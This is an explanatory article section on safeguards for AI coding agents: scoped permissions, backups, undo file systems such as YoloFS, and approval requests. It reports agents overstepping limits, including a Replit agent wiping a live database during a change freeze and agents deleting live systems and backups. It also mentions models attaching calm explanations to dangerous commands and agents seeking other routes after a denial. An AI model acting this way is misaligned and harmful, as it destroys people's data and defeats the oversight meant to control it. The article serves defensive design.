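Permissions are stronger than instructions because the agent can't overlook them. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives from a live database during a freeze on all changes. The freeze was a policy, and the agent still had the access to change the database. At PocketOS, a token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Crane complained that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup process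 had steered the user towards the broadest one.

Lists of forbidden commands are a weaker restriction because they check only a command's text, and its effect may depend on the contents of a script it runs. Restricting access to the file or database itself covers every command that might touch it.

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them along with the original. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website when it ran a command that removed the live system behind a course platform. Fortune (2026) traced this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which made the real system look safe to delete. The automated backups disappeared too, putting two and a half years of data at risk until Amazon's cloud service restored a copy, according to AI Incident Database. Two months later, PocketOS lost access to its recent backups when the agent deleted the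 volume, and the newest copy it could restore itself was three months old. Depending on the provider to recover deleted data is risky, although it worked for both companies.

If an agent can undo each command, it can repair some of its own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds every change aside until the user accepts it and shows the agent what each command changed. They gave Claude Code 11 small tasks in which a routine command had a hidden side effect that destroyed files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agent with YoloFS needed 0.4 approvals per task instead of 0.9 and succeeded just as often. YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password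 can't be undone.

Undoing an agent's change can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file exactly to its original state and erased the later edit. A method that merged the versions instead kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and made no change to the file if both edits were on the same line. Before relying on an undo instead of an approval, teams should test it on files that other people have changed since the agent's edit.

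### What an approval request should show

With these safeguards in place, only a few serious requests should still reach a person. Many current requests are hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most show only the raw command on one line, while file edits and plans get fuller previews. A developer asked to approve a command that runs a script therefore isn't shown what the script does.

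For the like button, a useful approval request might explain that the command will delete the "posts" table and its 12,000 rows from the live database, that the last separate backup is three hours old, and that the deletion can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. The harness should supply these facts where it can. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command, and recommends putting the harness's own warning first.

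A developer who denies a request should give the agent a reason. Agents often look for another way to do the task after a denial, which is helpful if the developer objected only to the method. If the developer didn't want the posts deleted at all, the agent needs to know that, or it may propose a different way to delete them.

An unanswered request should never count as approval. YoloFS denies access when a request times out, while four of the five harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely. Waiting is safe, but an agent that asks at midnight may sit idle until morning unless it can do other work.
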